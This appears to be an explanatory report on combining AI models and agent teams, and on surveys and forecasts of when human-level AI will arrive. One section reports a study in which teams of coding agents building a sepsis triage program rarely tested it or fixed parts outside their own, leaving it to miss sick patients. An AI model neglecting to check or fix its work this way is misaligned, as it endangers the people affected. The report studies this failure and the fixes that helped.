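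Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in only 1% of attempts, but a program can reliably check any answer. If the model makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the checker will find a correct answer more than 99% of the time. Without the checker, about five of the 500 answers would still be correct, but nobody would know which ones, and picking an answer at random would succeed only 1% of the time.

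A majority vote can replace the checker if the model is usually right. Suppose five voters each answer correctly 70% of the time and make independent errors. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 31%, 36% and 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single voter.

Copies of one model share their training, so they make some of the same errors. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues with 14 pairings of models and benchmarks. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a vote among five was right 74.7%. Five independent voters, each right 67% of the time, would have reached about 80%, although the comparison is rough because the figures are averages over different tests.

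Combinations of models have done best in mathematics and programming because a proof checker or a set of tests can pick one good attempt out of hundreds. Nobody has such a checker for a legal strategy or a business plan, so a system working on those has to rely on votes or on another model's judgement, which may contain the same errors.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

A symbolic engine can also do part of the reasoning. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in which a language model and a deduction engine take turns. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry until it reaches the goal or can deduce nothing new. Many proofs depend on adding a well-chosen point to the diagram, which the engine can't do, so the language model adds it.

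One of their examples is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC. The engine gets stuck, so the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. Harder problems may need several extra points.

On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the engine alone solved 14 and GPT-4 alone solved none. GPT-4 connected to the engine solved 15. AlphaGeometry, which pairs the engine with its own language model, solved 25, nearly as many as an average gold medallist. Its language model did much better than GPT-4 because it had trained on 100 million theorems and proofs that the engine generated from random diagrams, with extra training on the roughly nine million that needed points added to the diagram. AlphaGeometry is good evidence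 for combining methods but weaker evidence for connecting existing models, because its language model had to be trained to work with the engine.

Later versions added more parts. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry passed the gold-medal standard when the researchers added an older method that turns geometry into algebra. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues made the engine over 300 times faster, built a new language model on Google's Gemini and let several searches share proven facts. The system solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. The researchers also tried using Gemini to translate 44 problems into the engine's language, and it succeeded on 33.

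*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which covers other areas of mathematics. AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. A neural network suggests the next steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries the promising steps, and Lean rejects any that are invalid and returns what remains to be proved. Reinforcement learning improves the network, using about 80 million formal problems that a Gemini model translated from ordinary mathematics.

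On the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated easier or more general variants of the target problem and trained on those before trying again. This raised its success rate on two sets of competition problems by 15 percentage points compared with a long search alone. The training changed the network's weights during use, which most LLM systems don't do.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, enough for a silver medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*. People had to translate the problems first, and the computing took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini reached the gold standard, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). VentureBeat reported that it scored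 35 points out of 42 within the competition's 4.5 hours and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Gemini still used a kind of search, exploring several solutions in parallel, but it no longer needed the specialised systems.

Proof checkers remained useful, however. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes an agent that combines the proof checker Lean with an off-the-shelf frontier model, with no additional training. The agent proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition, and formal versions of all six problems from the 2026 IMO. The general model did the work that a specialised network had done in AlphaProof, and Lean still checked the proofs.

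Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement it receives. Someone still has to check that the statement means what they intended, which is harder for a large program than for a competition problem, and most other work has no formal statement.

### Hassabis on joining an LLM to a world model

Another approach is to combine trained models that have different abilities. Suppose an LLM generates a plan for a household robot to clear the table by stacking the plates. A world model might predict that the stack will fall over, and the LLM could then revise the plan so that the robot carries half the plates at a time.

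The two models could exchange text, but text loses details such as the exact angle of a plate. Engineers can instead train a small adapter, a network that converts one model's internal numbers into a form the other can use. In some LLMs that accept pictures, the numbers for a picture pass through an adapter and enter the LLM much as words do. Training only the adapter takes relatively little compute because the original models can stay unchanged. If engineers then train all the parts together, the result is closer to a single new model.

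Hassabis thinks world models will be critical to AGI and spends most of his research time on them, The Decoder reported when Google released Gemini 3. He mentioned Genie 3, which generates scenes a user can explore, and SIMA 2, a Gemini-based agent that acts in virtual worlds. An agent like SIMA 2 could practise in scenes Genie generates, and Google DeepMind already uses world models internally to train robots and other agents.

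Hassabis seems closer to believing in a single general model than in a permanent set of specialised ones. *Decoding DeepMind's Vision*, an analysis of one of his interviews, describes an "omni-model" that would merge the abilities of today's specialised models into one system.

Hassabis wants models that keep learning after training, but he said in an interview for Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Merging two models that lack this ability doesn't obviously produce one that has it.

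### From "The Society of Mind" to patchwork AGI

The idea that intelligence could come from many limited parts is much older than LLMs. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. In one of his examples, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on others that find a block, pick it up and put it on top, and those rely on still simpler agents. Minsky's agents were far simpler than an LLM, so his theory is about how intelligence might arise from parts that have none.

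In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expected general abilities to come from a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep gaining abilities even if no single agent in it could do everything.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call a similar possibility "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent coordinates work on a financial report while others search for news, extract figures from company filings and run code to analyse trends. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that companies will use cheaper specialists because the largest model is too expensive for most tasks, and that general intelligence might appear gradually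 as those specialists learn to find and hire each other.

The financial example is less convincing than it looks. Each agent lacks an ability mainly because the designers gave it only one tool, and a single current model with all the tools could probably write the report. The economic argument is stronger, though it explains why companies might use many agents better than it explains why those agents would become generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues present patchwork AGI as a possibility that safety researchers have neglected, not as a forecast. As evidence of it, they would look for networks that routinely solve problems no single member can, across a wide enough range of subjects.

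They also allow a weaker form in which the network sets the goals and hires people for narrow or physical jobs. A network that hired an electrician to wire a house might count as patchwork AGI in this sense, but not as HLMI, because a person would do the wiring.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always been social. In their view, language, writing and bureaucracy made people more capable by organising them, without improving individual brains. They expect AI to develop similarly, through large societies of people and agents.

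Some evidence for combining models comes from research on single models. When reinforcement learning rewards a model only for accurate answers, its written reasoning increasingly resembles a conversation between people with different perspectives who question and correct each other. Prompting a model to do more of this made it more accurate on hard problems. But one model generated the whole conversation, so someone who expects a single model to reach general intelligence could cite the same result.

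### Can a combination have an ability that its parts lack?

The surveys by Grace and colleagues, Julian Michael and colleagues, and AAAI did not include a direct question about whether existing models could be combined into a general intelligence. AAAI's question about symbolic methods came closest, but it concerned only one kind of combination. Most of those who answered it wanted symbolic methods to make up a large share. The interview questions that Field and colleagues published are about AI that automates AI research. The arguments on each side are therefore much clearer than the number of researchers who accept them.

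People who expect a single general model to win regard most combinations as temporary. An elaborate system compensates for a weakness that a better model later removes, as happened at the IMO between 2024 and 2025. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with agents. A single GPT-5, using a vote over five answers, beat the most sophisticated teams of the older GPT-4o with less than half as many tokens. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* gives a reason to expect more of this, because a team with carefully designed roles has a lot of human knowledge about problem solving built into it.

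The most serious objection to combining existing models is that a combination can't supply an ability that every model in it lacks. If none of today's models can keep learning, the objection goes, a system made of a thousand of them can't either.

A group can gain an ability from its records, tools or organisation, even if every member stays the same. Ten forgetful people, for example, could keep a diary. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

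A group can also be necessary when each member has different information. In an example adapted from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, three agents each see one tossed coin and must work out whether the number of heads is odd. One agent, or two who share what they saw, can only guess, but all three together can always get the answer. A single agent that saw all three coins would do just as well. If every agent starts with the same information, messages between them can't add to it and can only help the agents use it better.

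AlphaProof partly answers the objection about continual learning, since its training program kept changing the network during use. Drexler's collection of services could also learn, by training a new service when it met an unfamiliar task. But AlphaProof could learn from its attempts because Lean checked them reliably. An agent in an office might wait months to find out whether it had handled a client well, and several other things would have affected the outcome. The objection therefore doesn't rule out a combined system in principle, but continual learning is still an unsolved engineering problem.

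On one benchmark, models do much better on questions about simple observations than on questions about what would have happened if something had been different. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) predicts that neither scaling nor reasoning training alone will bring the two scores within ten points of each other, but that adding software to coordinate and check an unchanged model will close most of the gap. A single model that closed the gap without such software would refute the paper's central claim.

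### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest public success for many agents working together came in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed. The agents proved that it can when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

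OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the run worked. Researchers divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

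The successful group had around 10,000 agents. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. Chan and colleagues roughly equate 500,000 tokens with a day of research. At that rate, the output represents 260,000 working days, or about a thousand years of work for one person. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The controversy arose because two mathematicians had been working on closely related problems.

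This shows that a very large team of agents can do original research, but not how much the teamwork contributed. Every agent ran on an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version during the run. It did not publish a comparison with 10,000 agents working separately, or with a few agents working for much longer. People also chose the problem, moved the agents and decided when the groups should share ideas, so the agents did not organise themselves.

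### Single agents against teams

Controlled experiments are less impressive than the Navier–Stokes run, but they can separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs, giving each the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table shows the worst and best team designs on each type of task, relative to a single agent.

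| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis suited a team because agents could investigate different sources at the same time, whereas each step in the game depended on the one before. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the materials. A team assigned separate agents to find the recipe, check the materials and make the wall, although the recipe was available instantly and every agent could see the materials. The team used much of its budget on messages.

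Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is only a rule of thumb, because their statistical model explained just 37% of the variation in results and the strongest AI models they tested, such as GPT-5, are now old. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's decision to use 10,000 agents on a famous unsolved problem, which a single agent would presumably almost never solve.

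Many earlier claims that teams of agents outperform single agents came from unfair comparisons. A team of five agents that talk for two rounds makes about ten calls to a model, and researchers often compared it with a single agent that made one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 cases from published studies in which a team beat a single answer, and in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. Single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when one agent can't make good use of all the text it is working with.

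Discussion can even make a group less accurate. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a simple vote. During a debate, agents can correct wrong answers, but they can also abandon right ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 15% chance of switching to a wrong one. If 70% of the agents start with the right answer, only 68.5% have it after one round. With these chances, discussion helps only when fewer than two thirds of the agents start out right.

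Teams of LLM agents do better when an expert designs them for a particular task. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that systems that design their own teams usually lost to a vote over five answers, even though some cost up to ten times as much. On a financial task with many separate calculations, a team designed by the researchers beat the automatic designs and usually the vote as well. Ordinary code divided the work and compared the results, so the agents only had to find and calculate the numbers. This is stronger support for combining models with reliable software than for letting a large group of agents organise itself.

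*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design". That seems right for everyday work, where a customer would notice the extra cost and delay.

### How teams fail

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in teams of AI agents. The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Better models may make fewer mistakes of each kind, but some failures come from how a team divides responsibility.

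*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching enough of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

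In some runs, a single agent built the whole program, and in others, a manager divided the work among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was around 35 points for two other recent models and small for two weaker models.

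The agents in a team were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished program or notice that it missed sick patients. Those that did notice were less likely to try to fix it, because the problem lay outside their own part. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have found it among bystanders in emergencies. The team lacked an ability that every member had when working alone, which is the reverse of the usual objection to combining models.

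A group chat didn't reliably solve the problem, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best solution was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Together, these two changes brought the team back to roughly the level of a single agent.

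The evidence was weaker on a second task, a program for recommending news articles. Teams again recommended more misinformation than single agents, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only five models, all from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently. They also used one of the five to classify the agents' behaviour. Still, the sepsis result supports Evans and colleagues' view that people need to put as much effort into designing institutions for agents as into building the agents.

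## When do researchers expect human-level AI, and how good have such forecasts been?

Published estimates of when human-level AI will arrive range from "already here" to the next century. Much of that spread reflects disagreement about what today's systems lack, but some of it comes from how people ask the question. The AI Impacts surveys are the best evidence that the way of asking matters, because the survey team asked different researchers nearly the same question in different ways.

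### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking nearly identical questions about timing. In 2022 they contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 they added four more venues. The table gives the years by which the respondents' combined forecast reaches each stated probability.

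| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Even chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Even chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved by only one year in the six years to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Surveying a larger pool of authors doesn't explain the jump, since those from the two original conferences gave almost exactly the same date as the rest.

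However, respondents to the later survey gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare.

Forecasts differed greatly depending on where respondents had studied. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. By 2023 the Asian group expected it only 11 years earlier than everyone else. Neither seniority nor number of citations had a clear effect on forecasts in either survey.

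Grace (2025) said in *FAQ* in October that she had run a fourth survey in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". AI Impacts lists nothing newer on its blog, so the most recent published round predates reasoning models, GPT-5 and the mathematical results of 2026.

### How three answers become a date

No respondent drew a probability curve. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues combined the answers as follows:

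1. They fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, as closely as possible to each person's three points.
2. For every future year, they read off the probability on each person's curve.
3. They averaged those probabilities across everyone.
4. They reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 95% chance of arriving by 2047 and another gives it a 5% chance. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the even-odds date, although the two researchers strongly disagree about whether HLMI will have arrived by then.

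Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers on full automation of labour. For the years 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100%. The published date of 2116 falls between these two groups. Because some respondents thought full automation might never happen, the original method doesn't put its probability at 80% until 2843.

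A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always match a respondent's three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match every answer exactly, and the overall result changed little.

The forecast changed more when Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean and merged the questions about tasks and occupations. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski says he has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, but he is much surer that reports should show how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%, which a single date doesn't show.

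### Tasks, occupations, years and probabilities

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour have nearly the same definition, yet the dates by which respondents collectively gave them a 50% chance of arriving were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey, and even further apart in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent about only one of the two, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

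Some respondents may have confused full automation with adoption, but the questions also differed in other ways that might explain the gap. People who answered about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations were not, and they first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Most people can think of an occupation that is hard to automate more easily than a task that is, and doing so may well have led respondents to choose a later final date. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

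Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they joined it, and extended that rate into the future. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation of labour. However, an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents supply years or probabilities. Half of them received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, and the other half did the reverse. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers either way. But in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the people who supplied years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while those who supplied probabilities gave only 30% for 20 years ahead and didn't reach 50% until 40 years ahead.

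Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got 17 years (2040) from the group asked to name a year and 34 years (2057) from the group given a year. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The groups differed in the same way in 2016 and 2022, so the effect isn't specific to one sample. A possible reason is that someone asked to name the year when the chance reaches 90% must assume that such a year will come, whereas someone given a year can answer 0%.

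Together, these two effects can make the same community look very confident or very doubtful. Grace and colleagues assigned people to questions at random, so the groups should have held similar opinions. Those asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task gave a median answer of 2043, while those asked for the probability that machines could do every occupation by 2073 gave a median answer of 10%.

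### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offers more recent forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*, its first full report, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. Many of the same people answer every survey, so the organisers can track changes in individuals' views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its definition of AGI excludes physical work, so it sets an easier target than HLMI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters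 also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The often-quoted 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel will reach such a verdict this century. There is a 20% chance that it won't, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%). For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability must be 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065 and puts the even-odds date around 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

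Experts in 2026 therefore gave a later date than AI researchers had given in 2023, even though their target was easier and AI had progressed rapidly in the two and a half years between. One explanation is that LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. Another is that the panelists were predicting when the panel would vote that a system meets the definition. An expert who is sure that such a system will exist in 2040, but expects most colleagues to dispute it until 2046, should answer 2046. The definition covers every non-physical occupation, so the panel could easily take several years to agree that a system meets it.

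Settling a question by majority vote can also distort the probabilities experts give. An expert certain that 55% of the panel would vote yes should answer 100%, while one certain that 45% would should answer 0%, even though they expect nearly the same split.

Similar wording had already caused a mistake in 2025. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked the experts what share of the panel would eventually say each description was closest to reality. Their launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid progress, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. A reader objected that the experts had given no such probability. An expert who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of a divided panel to choose "rapid". The organisers corrected the report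 to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid description.

The eighth wave's question did call for a probability, and its 80% is the probability of a majority verdict. The organisers had no earlier AGI forecast to compare it with, but they did repeat a question about how important AI will be in 2040. It used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most people's answers changed by less than a point.

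### Dates from named researchers

On 6 November 2025, six people who had just received the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering discussed AI in London. The *Financial Times* journalist Madhumita Murgia asked how many years machines would take to match the intelligence of a person, or at least a clever animal such as an octopus. The Singju Post published a transcript that attributes some of the closing answers to the wrong people. PYMNTS's *AI Execs Say Tech Already Surpasses Humans in Some Ways* and Mindplex's *AI experts discuss AGI timeline at Future of AI Summit* help identify the correct speakers.

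LeCun said human-level intelligence would not be a single event. He expected significant progress towards a new paradigm over five to ten years, and thought the rest would take longer than people expect. Li said machines were already superhuman at some things, such as recognising 22,000 kinds of object, but human intelligence would always have a critical place. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said AI was already general enough to be useful and the question of when it would reach human level was academic. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, thought it was the wrong question because the aim should be to help people, not replace them.

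Hinton changed the question to one he could answer, which was when a machine would always win a debate with a person. He said this would probably happen within 20 years. Bengio saw no reason why machines could not eventually do almost everything people do. He noted that the length of the tasks AI could plan had grown exponentially for six years. If that continued, AI would reach an employee's level in about five years, but only for one category of engineering work. He advised everyone to remain agnostic.

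Since then, Hassabis has begun to sound more confident. In January 2026 he estimated that human-level AGI was "five to 10 years" away, according to Fortune (2026). At Google's developer conference in May he said it was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. These remarks are compatible, because someone can expect AGI in seven years and still think it possible in five.

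LeCun's forecasts have changed less. In December 2023 he said that human-level AI could take "decades" (IBTimes UK, *AI Will Take "Decades" to Reach Human-Level Intelligence, Says Godfather of AI*). At a Davos meeting while he was still at Meta, he expected a new kind of AI to emerge within three to five years (World Economic Forum transcript). His estimate in London was longer. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that he said at a summit in India that superintelligence might not arrive in his lifetime. Shortly before, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that early versions could appear within a few years.

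| Person | When | What they were dating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | November 2025 | General intelligence good enough to be useful | Already here |
| Sam Altman | February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | Possibly within a few years |
| Demis Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | Possibly within five years |
| Yoshua Bengio | November 2025 | An employee's level in one kind of engineering | About five years if a trend continues |
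| Yann LeCun | November 2025 | Significant progress towards a new paradigm | Five to ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | November 2025 | A machine that always wins a debate | Within 20 years |

These researchers were nearly all forecasting different things, so their estimates can't be averaged. Hinton's debating machine, for example, might exist long before LeCun's robot that is as clever as a cat. Several of the estimates are also hard to prove wrong. Hassabis only called AGI possible, so he wouldn't be wrong if it hadn't appeared by 2031. The survey forecasts are easier to score because they come with probabilities.

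### Forecasts that were too slow

The panel's biggest miss so far concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

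An early success doesn't by itself make a 60% forecast wrong, but the panel's experts presumably spread that 60% over the whole period. If the chance was the same every year, it was about 6% a year, or roughly 7% for the time between the forecast and the Navier–Stokes proof. They evidently thought such an early success was unlikely.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about a stricter version, in which AI solves a long-standing problem without further human input. Their respondents expected this to happen about 20 years after AI wrote a bestselling novel. People helped steer OpenAI's agents, so the September result doesn't quite meet that standard, but it is still far ahead of what the respondents expected.

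Forecasts for programming became outdated even faster. LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on the hardest set in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted. Later scores could be lower because the problems change over time.

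The eighth wave had a similar problem. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In April 2026, the longest tasks that any model completed 80% of the time took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

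Earlier forecasters had underestimated AI in mathematics as well. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, who had excellent records on other subjects, gave about a 2% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The tournament's subject experts gave about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

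### Forecasts that were too fast

The earliest failed forecasts were the most ambitious. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, which amounts to forecasting something close to HLMI by 1985.

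More recent researchers have made smaller mistakes of the same kind. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who later worked at OpenAI, published probabilities for what AI would achieve in 2017. He then scored his own forecasts, more openly than most people who make bold predictions in interviews. He had given a 70% chance of superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long exploration before any reward, and a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved. Neither happened that year. He was right about other things, including a different game, and some forecasts made at 70% should turn out wrong.

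Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists is probably the best-known recent forecasting failure. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later he could point to teams at Anthropic where this was true, but it was not true of the software industry as a whole. People who run AI companies see what their best engineers do with the newest models, and can easily assume that everyone else is only a few months behind.

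Some forecasts in the 2016 AI Impacts survey were too early and others too late. Levermore (2023) compared the survey's median forecasts for 32 tasks with what AI could publicly do by February 2023. The table shows some of the tasks whose timing researchers misjudged.

| Task | Median time to an even chance, from 2016 | Achieved by early 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Play Angry Birds better than the best people | 4 years | No |
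| Beat the best StarCraft players | 5 years | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 5.5 years | No |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 10 years | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions well | 10 years | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 10 years | Yes |

AI had progressed faster than researchers expected at text and programming and more slowly at games and robotics. Some of the misses depend on the survey's exact wording. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players in 2019, for example, but the question required a system that saw only video of the screen. Levermore also admits his judgements were somewhat subjective.

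The forecasts for mathematics also turned out wrong, but later. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, within 35 years. By 2026 an AI agent had proved nearly every problem in a collection from that competition.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. He also calculated a Brier score for their forecasts, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if AI achieves the task and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

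The experts scored 0.21, where lower is better. Levermore then multiplied their predicted times for every task by 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.27. Dividing the times by 1.5 instead worsened it to 0.29. In 2023, then, the researchers seemed neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall.

A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew only that AI would manage ten of the 32 tasks could have matched it by giving every task a 31% chance. But nobody knew that number in 2016, and predicting it was an achievement. The experts also seem to have had some idea which tasks were easier. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, though he shuffled them only once and 32 tasks is a small sample.

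A group of forecasters did reasonably well over a shorter period. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who entered its exercise for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores. They underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public concern about AI. The benchmark result is hard to reconcile with the LEAP experts' performance on programming, but these forecasters had chosen to enter and expected fast progress. Their median date for AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task was 2030.

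### From short-range to long-range forecasts

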